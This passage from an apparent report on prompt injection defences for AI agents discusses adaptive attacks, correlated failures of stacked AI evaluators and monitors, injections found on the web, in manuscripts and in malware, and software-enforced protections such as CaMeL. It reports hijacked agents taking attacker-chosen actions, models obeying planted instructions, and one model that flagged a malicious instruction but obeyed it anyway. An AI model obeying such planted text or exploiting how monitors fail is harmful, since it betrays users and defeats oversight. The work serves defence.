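A fixed test uses the same attacks whatever the defence does, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing them to get past it. Narisetty and colleagues write that other researchers tried adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past the majority more than 90% of the time.

The defences did stop the attacks that their developers tried, and those researchers hadn't found errors in the original measurements. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the mistake was to assume that a defence that resists a known set of attacks will also resist attackers, who can try other attacks.

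The Trajectory Labs evaluation falls between a fixed and an adaptive test. Its attacks were optimised, which makes them harder to resist than attacks copied from old papers, but the optimisation stopped at Opus 4.7. A real attacker has no reason to stop there. Claude Code is on public sale, so an attacker can practise against the current version on their own machine for as long as they like and approach a victim only when the attack works. The victim then faces a single attempt with a high chance of success. Rehberger's result is a reasonable example of what such practice can achieve.

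However, an adaptive test can still understate the risk if its attacks are weak. Narisetty and colleagues tried both standard and adaptive attacks on Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against rules. The agent was the small open model from their undefended tests. The standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive ones 2.6%. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they can always use the standard attack. The researchers suspect that the changes they made to get past the defence also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. They say the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

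A buyer who reads that a product survived adaptive testing needs to know what the attacker could see and how many attempts they had. It also helps to know whether the same attack method has broken other systems, because if it hasn't, the product may have survived only because the method was poor.

### Where the hostile text arrives

Products also score differently because testers put the hostile text in different places. VentureBeat cites an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document its developer published with the model to report test results. In a constrained coding environment, attackers failed in all 200 attempts without added safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1%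 with them.

The safeguards helped with the graphical interface, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more often than not. Anyone who saw only that result would have called the product unusable, although the coding result alone would have led them to call the problem solved.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested a complete agent under more realistic conditions than most studies. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that works with a user's email, chats and files, on a live server with real test accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Their 169 attacks arrived by seven routes, including email, shared documents, web pages and group chats. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text had influenced the agent and the attacker's goal had been achieved. They checked for the goal in places such as outgoing mail and transaction records.

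The attack success rate ranged from 10.7% to 29.6% (18 to 50 of 169 attacks) across the five models tested behind the agent. All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded with every model. Only about three of the other 154 succeeded against the most resistant model, so without the group chats its rate would have been about 2% instead of 10.7%.

The risk depends on where a company uses its agent. A company that never connects its agent to a group chat could use the lower figure, but even 10.7% is too low for one whose agent sits in a busy channel with outside members. The uniform failure also suggests a cause outside the models. Zhao and colleagues note that agent software can pass a group-chat message to the model in a role reserved for instructions. If it does, even a model that follows role labels perfectly will obey instructions from a stranger. Testing the model alone would miss this problem, and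 a better model might not fix it.

Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and a check on each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the defence intercepted every attack that would otherwise have reached its goal and interrupted 1% of 899 harmless tool calls. But the undefended agent had fallen for at most 50 attacks with any model, so the defence had at most about 50 to stop. Stopping all 50 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The researchers designed the defence around this benchmark and warn against treating it as general protection. Some interceptions just asked a person for approval, which stops the attack only if the person refuses.

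### Results for newer models

Later system cards report lower rates. The Decoder reports from the system card for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though this result holds only with auto mode's protections on. If the scenarios are independent, zero successes in 129 gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate. This is somewhat stronger evidence than 72 scenarios provide, but Anthropic ran the test itself.

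On the Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts, the failure rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5, 2.8% for Fable 5 and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is a substantial improvement over Opus 4.8, but the differences among the three newer models are too small to be a good reason for a buyer to choose one over another. Fable 5 also had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, and its results on the two tests can both be correct.

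In August 2026, OpenAI added prompt injection results to the system card for GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the failure rate was low when attacks came directly through chat and higher when they came through tools and outside content. This fits the Trajectory Labs result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The chat figure describes an attack by the user, so it isn't relevant to a company whose agent uses tools.

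Companies disclose different test results, so their models can't be ranked fairly. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several models from the first half of 2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and the browser) and showed how the attacks' success rate rose with repeated attempts. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a single score, based on known attacks through connections to outside services. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3 models in the documents that VentureBeat examined. A company that publishes rates for repeated attempts will tend to have the highest published attack success rates, because its tests gave the attacker more chances.

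OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 5.83% figure from July may therefore be too high for Codex users who have moved to the newer model. Measuring the difference would require rerunning the same 72 scenarios with the newer model and the newer Auto-review.

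## Does adding a second check multiply the protection?

Multiplying the rate at which attacks hijack an agent by the rate at which its evaluator misses dangerous actions is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the evaluator is no worse at catching a hijacked agent's actions than at catching the dangerous actions in its own test. In that case, if attacks hijack the agent one time in ten and the evaluator misses one dangerous action in ten, one attack in a hundred succeeds.

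### The calculation

An attack succeeds when the agent proposes the action the attacker wants and the evaluator lets it run:

*P*(success) = *P*(hijack) × *P*(miss | hijack)

The last term is the evaluator's miss rate on the actions that hijacked agents propose. An action that never reaches the evaluator counts as a miss. Component tests usually measure the miss rate on dangerous actions that the testers collected or invented instead.

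Suppose attacks hijack the agent 10% of the time, and the evaluator has a 10% miss rate in a component test. Multiplying the two rates gives an attack success rate of 1%. If the evaluator misses 60% of the actions that hijacked agents propose, however, 6% of attacks succeed. The evaluator still stops four hijacks in ten, but attacks succeed six times as often as in the first calculation.

Multiplying miss rates can also overstate the risk. A hijacked agent that tries to send passwords to a stranger may be easier to catch than an overeager one that reads too much permission into a vague request. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data. If every attacker tried an obvious leak, multiplying by 17% would give too high an estimate.

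### Two evaluators may be worth little more than one

The same arithmetic applies to two evaluators in a row. Yang (2026) tested it directly in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. Yang gave them to four language models and to a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

Two of the models, both versions of Claude, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both models, but 5.2% did (29 of 560). When one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

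The rules missed more actions (13.4%) than either model, but they worked better as a second check. The rules and one of the models together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

For the two Claude models, the number of layers is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. Across all pairs of models it was 1.2 to 1.4, and for the rules paired with one model it was 1.9 to 2.1. In these ranges, a request for human review counts as a miss. Using models from different companies barely helped, as one from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were equivalent to about 1.3 layers.

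A component can also improve without making the combination safer. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's own miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that the combinations of three models had missed.

No attacker in this test adapted to the evaluators, but someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a set they weren't written for. On another team's test cases, where every layer missed most of the actions, the rules and models were only about halfway to independence. Yang therefore says the test found no correlation between rules and models but did not establish that they are independent.

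The miss rate also depends on what human reviewers do. One model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if the reviewer would have stopped all 47 and 9.8% if the reviewer would have stopped none. The higher figure is the safer assumption for a company whose staff approve nearly every action referred to them.

### Why failures coincide

Some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose a fifth of dangerous actions are hard, and each of two evaluators misses half of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each evaluator misses 10% overall. Even if their mistakes on the hard actions are independent, together they miss 5% of all dangerous actions, not the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Yang notes that Eckhardt and Lee made this point in 1985 about separately written versions of the same program. In Yang's data, difficulty explained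 between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how he measured it.

Similar models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

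Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with 130 models. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the researchers measured how far agreement exceeded what chance would produce at each pair's accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

More capable models were more similar to each other. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model only 67% correct. An evaluator that resembles its agent may therefore accept too many of the agent's mistakes.

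Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between nine judges on a labelling task, making them equivalent to 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 votes. At that study's correlation of 0.36, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.8.

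All this work on exam questions and labels concerns ordinary mistakes, not attacks. Under attack, what evaluators read may matter more than which models they run. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested evaluators that approve payments by checking them against one of three records: an emailed invoice, the company's own vendor file or the vendor's website. Each of four small models checked payments against each record separately, which made twelve evaluators.

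Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved relied on one of the records and fooled only evaluators that read that record. Reading the same record predicted which evaluators would fail together (a correlation of 0.70), while running the same model did not (0.01). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the same pattern, resisting nearly all the planted instructions but approving frauds that matched a forged record.

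Three evaluators that read the same invoice provide little more protection against a forged invoice than one does. A model that compares a payment with a forged invoice and finds that they match has reasoned correctly from false evidence, so a more capable model, or one from another company, would reach the same conclusion. This is compatible with the work on similar models.

The agent and evaluator would tend to fail together even if they shared no model, training or inputs, because of how the actions are selected. After a successful hijack, the evaluator checks an action that the attacker chose and the agent was willing to propose, rather than a random dangerous action. An attacker who expects an evaluator will prefer an action that fits the user's task, such as the refund to the wrong account. The agent may also be more willing to propose such an action because it looks like part of the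 job. If so, choosing that action makes both the hijack and the evaluator's mistake more likely.

### The case for a blind evaluator

Anthropic argues that its two layers, a scanner and a classifier, "compound". An attacker has to get hostile text past the scanner and then make the agent propose a call that the classifier classifies as both safe and what the user wanted. The classifier never receives the hostile text. Anthropic concludes that getting past both is "significantly harder than either alone".

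The design removes an important cause of joint failure, because the injected text that misled the agent can't directly influence the classifier. But the attacker can still choose an action that looks right, and some actions are hard for any evaluator to judge.

Two layers are very likely harder to beat than one, since the evaluator only has to stop some of the attacks that get past the first layer. This doesn't mean that the miss rates multiply. Showing that they do would require the classifier's miss rate on actions proposed by hijacked agents, which Anthropic hasn't published. The Trajectory Labs evaluation couldn't measure this rate for Claude Code, because only about two attacks succeeded even with the evaluator off.

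### What the Codex rates imply

Attacks on Codex succeeded often enough to allow a rough calculation. Anthropic published success rates of 19.03% with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, so the rate with Auto-review was about 31% of the rate with Full Access.

In OpenAI's own test, its reviewer missed 9.8% of prompt injection cases across all categories. If it had missed the same share here, about 1.9% of the attacks would have succeeded (13 of 720). The actual figure was 5.83% (42 of 720), about three times what multiplication predicts.

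The reviewer may not be responsible for the difference, because the sandbox, which Full Access lacks, could make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose the same 137 attacks that succeeded with Full Access also hijacked the agent in Auto-review mode. Each of these invented cases would produce the published result:

| What happened to the 137 hijacks | Reached the reviewer | Approved by the reviewer | Reviewer's miss rate |
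|---|---|---|---|
| All of them went to the reviewer | 137 | 42 | 31% |
| 40 succeeded inside the sandbox without review | 97 | 2 | 2% |
| The agent gave up on 80 when the sandbox blocked it | 57 | 42 | 74% |

The 31% is therefore best read as the share of successful attacks that remained after OpenAI added both the sandbox and the reviewer. It describes these attacks on this version of Codex, not the reviewer's general miss rate.

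### What happens when developers stack defences

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences against indirect prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and did simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence and 4.2% of the time with a filter that limits which tools the agent can use.

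The table shows what happened when the researchers combined the tool filter with each of three defences that work on text. The prediction assumes that each defence removes the same proportion of attacks whether or not the other is present.

| Text defence | Attack success alone | With the tool filter, predicted | With the tool filter, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers around outside content | 11.2% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
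| Filter for suspected injections | 6.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Model-based check of content | 12.9% | 4.1% | 7.1% |

The defences' separate scores would have been a poor guide to which one to add to the tool filter. The markers did little alone, but worked much better with the tool filter than multiplying the separate rates predicts. The injection filter did far better alone than the markers but added nothing to the tool filter. More attacks succeeded when the model-based check was added to the tool filter than with the tool filter alone, although that difference could be chance, since each rate comes from 240 attacks on only 40 tasks.

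The combination of markers and tool filter also did worse against attacks designed for it, with the attack success rate rising from 0.4% to 8%. A stack of four defences had stopped every fixed attack, but it also let through 8% of attacks designed for it. When the researchers replayed those attacks with no defences, only 14% succeeded, so the four defences prevented fewer than half of the successes.

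Layers of defence help most when each covers a route that the others leave open. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined four defences: authenticating messages between agents, cleaning the text that tools pass to agents, limiting the agents' privileges and monitoring for unusual behaviour. Together they reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) warns that layers which fail for the same reasons give little more protection than one.

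### False blocks add up

When every layer can veto an action, a dangerous action gets through only if all of them miss it, but a harmless action gets through only if none of them objects. For independent layers with false-block rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…

When each layer blocks only a small share of harmless actions, the share they block together is roughly the sum of their individual shares. Four layers that each block 5% of harmless actions would together block about 18.5% if their errors were independent. If the layers tend to block the same harmless actions, the total is lower, so similar layers cause fewer extra interruptions but also add less protection.

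Even a low rate of blocking harmless calls matters over a long session. An evaluator that blocks 0.4% of them, as Claude Code's did in March, has about a 33% chance of blocking at least one out of 100 harmless calls. Adding a second, independent evaluator with the same rate would raise that chance to 55%.

A second check may be unable to stop an action that the first has allowed. Claude Code's second pass, for example, can only release actions that the first has blocked. A buyer who hears that a product checks actions twice should find out whether both checks have to approve.

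Stacked defences can also interfere with each other. In Chen and colleagues' tests without attacks, the agent completed 80% of its tasks with no defences and 5% with all four. If each defence had reduced task completion independently, the agent would have completed about 40%, based on their separate results. The researchers traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between the defences and only 6 to a single defence. For example, one defence added markers to a file's ID, so the agent couldn't open the file. Another removed evidence that a later check needed to approve an action. When the researchers preserved some of this lost information, completion rose to 35% and the fixed attacks still failed.

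An attack success rate of zero can therefore simply mean that the agent has stopped working. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a similar fault in a stack of four defences for an agent's memory. One component lost access to the stored memories, and every question failed until the researchers fixed the fault. They noticed it because the software crashed, but they warn that a silent failure could have been mistaken for a valid result.

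Vetoes also make it easier for attackers to disrupt a business, since they need to make only one evaluator refuse. Zanolini tested correct payments, most of them under attack, with evaluators running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Requiring every evaluator to approve blocked 31% of these payments, because an evaluator that read a forged record refused the payment. Requiring approval from evaluators that read at least two different records blocked none and let no fraud through.

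The two-record rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments with the twelve small-model evaluators, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. Both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. But one attack caused ten of the twelve evaluators to refuse correct payments, leaving only two that read the invoice. No approval rule could then both accept those payments and stop a fraud supported by a forged invoice. Zanolini solved this by adding ordinary software that compared the payment with the company's vendor file and that text couldn't influence.

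## Have attackers targeted AI reviewers outside the laboratory?

Scammers, malware authors and academics have all planted text meant to sway an AI reviewer. Confirmed successes are much rarer, and conference organisers, not attackers, were behind the best-documented one.

### A scam advertisement

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained hidden text addressed to AI systems that check advertisements, apparently to get the scam approved. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, calls this the first reported case of its kind.

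The researchers call the case a "bypass" in a heading, but they know of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad checker, so the page is evidence only of an attempt. To establish a success, an advertising platform would have to disclose that its AI reviewer had read the page and approved it because of the hidden text. Unit 42 rates the case "high severity", but it bases its ratings on what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeed.

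### Scans of the public web

Two companies published the results of searching the web for prompt injections in the same week of April 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots hold 2 to 3 billion pages each. Its researchers looked for well-known injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

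Most of the injections Google found were pranks or attempts to promote a business, guide AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A few aimed to steal data, and some aimed to make an agent delete its user's files. Google thought most of these came from individual site owners who were experimenting or joking, and it saw little use of the more advanced attacks researchers published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't say how many there were, so the increase could be a few dozen cases or thousands.

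The security company Forcepoint searched live sites for a few similar phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten verified cases, including attempts to make agents send money, reveal an access key or delete files. In at least one much milder case, a site owner wanted AI summaries to credit him. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real action, but he doesn't identify any victim or any agent that took such an action.

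In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for nearly 4,000 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They found another 3,312 instructions through two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387.

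| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total.

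Very few of these instructions targeted an AI system that judges anything. The only such target the researchers identified was hiring software, which 48 instructions, on 40 pages, tried to sway in favour of a job candidate. The researchers inferred that the 502 instructions demanding positive reviews were aimed at search and customer-support systems.

The instructions also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the affected pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models followed it in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text, compared with 0.6% for closed commercial models across all formats. Some of the apparent resistance came from models failing to produce a usable answer, which happened in about one run in eight, often because the page was too long. In six runs, a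 model pointed out the malicious instruction but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show how often a planted instruction would change a reviewer's verdict.

Sewani takes the reuse of identical text on several sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found much more reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions, but they say their data don't show coordination. People can copy text they have seen elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint reports, notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

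Reuse also makes trends hard to interpret. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, one template appeared on 1,463 pages that belonged to two hosts. If Google counted pages, one site owner could have caused much of the 32% rise by adding a line to every page.

### What the scans leave out

All three searches relied on known phrases, which a skilled attacker has good reason to avoid. Google's search method therefore partly explains the low sophistication it reports. Some attacks don't need an instruction, such as a false account number in a customer's refund request, which would match none of the phrases.

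Common Crawl also omits most social media and anything behind a login. An agent may read emails, support tickets, shared documents and private code, which an attacker can use to target one company instead of waiting for any agent to visit a web page. Khodayari and colleagues add that their search missed images and most text in languages other than English, and that a site may show AI agents and crawlers different pages. They describe their count as a lower bound.

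Google's latest snapshot dates from February 2026, a month before Anthropic described Claude Code's evaluator, so these scans provide little evidence of how attackers have responded to the evaluators now in use.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv to get favourable reviews from AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) counted 18 such manuscripts. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, though a trap could work just as well without asking for praise. The paper rejects this defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests.

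*Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one of these instructions on a language model and found no clear effect. The model's review included criticism despite the instruction to leave it out, and the model rated the paper very highly even without the instruction. This was one simple test, so other instructions may have worked. To confirm that an instruction worked in real peer review, an investigator would need to know which reviewers had used AI and what they would have written without the instruction.

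Conferences treated the attempt itself as an offence. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from ICML, a machine-learning conference that banned AI-written reviews that year. ICML said the ban didn't excuse authors who tried to exploit such reviews, and compared them to people who offer a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to accept it. Another conference, ICLR, classified hidden instructions as research misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

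ICML's statement made an exception for hidden text meant to detect AI use, and the next year its organisers used such text. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers added an instruction to every submitted paper telling any AI model that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use both by chance. They then looked for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI.

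The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. A person checked each one. The organisers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. These are confirmed cases of planted text changing what AI systems wrote in real peer reviews. In many cases the reviewer presumably hadn't noticed the change, even though the method was public for almost the whole review period.

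The 795 reviews don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without including the phrases. In the organisers' tests before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Models may resist a demand for praise more often, because it conflicts with the task of reviewing, whereas a model can include two odd phrases and still assess a paper honestly.

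The organisers of NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid instructions in papers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that one reviewer, Sören Auer, rejected a paper after noticing the text, because he assumed its authors had put it there. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper. Any company that scans for planted instructions could make the same mistake, because finding the text doesn't establish who wrote it or why.

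### Malware with messages for AI scanners

Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious code before anyone runs it, and malware authors have begun trying to mislead those models. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, an unfinished program containing text meant to make AI scanners report it as clean. Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the text and continued the analysis.

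Later that year, the security company Koi found a similar message in a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. The package posed as a popular programming tool and stole passwords and access keys from developers who installed it. Koi doesn't know whether the message fooled any scanner, but its own scanner flagged the package because of the message.

The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads of the package, but this doesn't show that the message worked. Another scanner had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, and npm hadn't removed the package. Developers could still install it nearly two years later because nobody had acted on that warning, a failure that didn't involve AI.

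In 2026, several malware authors added text apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to analyse a file or give up partway through, rather than judge it safe. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes an example for Apple computers and links it, with high confidence, to activity aligned with North Korea. SC Media reported in June that the security company Socket had found another in Hades, a family of malicious Python packages. JFrog's *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* describes a third, in a related worm, Shai-Hulud. In September, ESET's *GuardBreaker* covered a case that BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. By October, the practice was established enough for Fetterman's *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (2026) to review it under its own name, "AI-analysis evasion".

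These attackers were running real operations to steal data or install further malware, unlike most of the site owners in the web scans. But the evidence that their text worked is no better. SentinelLABS reports no test of the text. Socket calls the text in Hades a practical trick against naive systems that rely on a language model first, but says conventional detection methods still catch the malware. BugsToday notes that nobody has publicly identified a model or product that the ESET sample defeated.

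Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on how the surrounding software handles it. A scanner that treats a refusal as a clean result fails open and lets the malware through. BugsToday recommends sending files that trigger a refusal for closer examination. An agent product that fails closed, as Claude Code usually does, would respond to the same kind of text by stopping work rather than approving a dangerous action.

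### From judging content to judging actions

Almost all of these reviewers judged content that the attacker had written, such as an advertisement, a manuscript or a file, so they had to read the attacker's words. An evaluator that judges an agent's actions may never receive that text. OpenAI's reviewer is closer to the cases here because it can read tool outputs.

Planted text also has to hijack the agent before the evaluator's verdict matters, so even a reliable failure rate for ad checkers or malware scanners would be a poor estimate of an action evaluator's miss rate. None of these cases provides a reliable failure rate. Calculating one would require knowing how many hostile items reached an AI reviewer and how many it wrongly passed.

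The motive behind these attacks applies to action evaluators more readily than any rate drawn from them would. People wrote text to influence AI reviewers when a favorable verdict could sell a product, get a paper accepted or keep malware in circulation, and approval of a payment or a shell command can be worth much more. The clearest public defeat of a deployed action evaluator so far is Rehberger's demonstration against Claude Code, which was a researcher's test. The lack of known criminal cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack could appear in the evaluator's records only as an ordinary approval.

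## Which protections do not depend on the evaluator's judgement?

Some protections hold however persuasive an attacker's text is, because ordinary software enforces them without interpreting the text. James Anderson gave the standard description of such software, which he called a reference monitor, in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a protected resource against a policy. Narisetty and colleagues apply Anderson's three requirements to agents: the system must always invoke the monitor, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify.

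A language-model evaluator could meet the requirement that the system always invokes it. Claude Code and Codex let many actions run without review, but a company could send every action to an evaluator if it accepted the delay and expense.

Whether an evaluator is tamper-proof depends on what counts as tampering. A web page can't alter the evaluator's software or model. But if text in a tool call causes the evaluator to approve a dangerous action, the attacker gets the same result as tampering would have produced.

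A large language model is too big to verify, and no setting can change that. A programmer can read a rule that payments may go only to accounts in the vendor file and work out which payments it will allow, but nobody can do this with the billions of numbers that make up a large language model.

### An outsider's email and a payment

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to deal with an invoice that arrived by email. Anyone could have written the email. Under a model Kenneth Biba published in 1977, every program and piece of data has an integrity level, which reflects how much the system trusts it. A program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's level, and no program may change anything above its own level.

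The agent starts at the clerk's trust level and drops to the outsider's when it reads the email. It may still draft a payment, because a draft is only more untrusted text, but it can't authorise one, because the payment system accepts authorisation only from a trusted source. Either the clerk must approve the draft or trusted software must check it against the company's records, whatever the email says and whether or not the agent obeyed it.

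Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Here the agent would get a login that can create drafts but can't release money. Red Hat recommends restricted credentials like these so that a model that attempts something unsafe lacks permission to do it. The login limits the agent from the start, whereas the integrity label removes permissions only after the agent has read something untrusted.

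Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, turn labels into rules that software can check before each tool call. In one version, each piece of data carries two sets of people: those who may read it and those who could have written it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the software computes new labels:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

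writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

The software allows a consequential call only if everything that influenced it came from a trusted source. Anyone who could have written either of two documents could have influenced a summary of them. The software allows a message only if every recipient may read the contents, so a summary of two documents may go only to people who may read both. This rule doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what a hijacked agent can leak.

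These rules block much legitimate work when applied to an ordinary agent. Costa and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Without attacks, the rules cut average task completion across the four areas from 84% to 42%. Once the agent had read something untrusted, all its later calls inherited the untrusted label.

### Planning before reading

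In 2023, Willison proposed avoiding this problem by dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as "invoice amount", and the privileged model uses the name without seeing the answer. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this keeps untrusted data out of the privileged model's context, so that model keeps its trusted label.

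This design guarantees that the email can't determine which tools the planner calls, as long as the user's request contains no hostile text and the software never shows the planner a stored answer. It doesn't guarantee that the answers are true, so the email can still supply a false account number.

Costa and colleagues tested a stricter version in which the planner could pass untrusted data along, for example by forwarding an email, but no model could read it. No attack succeeded, even with the label checks off. However, the agent completed only about 46% of its tasks, since it couldn't do work that required reading untrusted data, such as summarising an email.

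CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends Willison's idea. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before any component opens the email. For the invoice, the program might look up the supplier's account in the company's records, get the amount from the quarantined model and create a payment.

A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value to track where it came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these tags as recording a value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. For example, a policy could deny any payment whose account number came from an email. A fixed plan alone would not prevent such a payment.

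*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Outside text may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a step to the plan. The guarantee assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Protection against false values and leaks also requires accurate tags and suitable policies.

CaMeL's interpreter also has to work as intended. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports unexpected behaviour in how the interpreter passes labels from one value to another. The loop that retries a failed plan runs outside the part that checks policies, so CaMeL doesn't fully meet the requirement that the system always invokes the monitor. Researchers can find these faults by reading the code and then fix them, which is an advantage over a language model. The paper's own interpreter comes with a mathematical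 proof that it follows its specification.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

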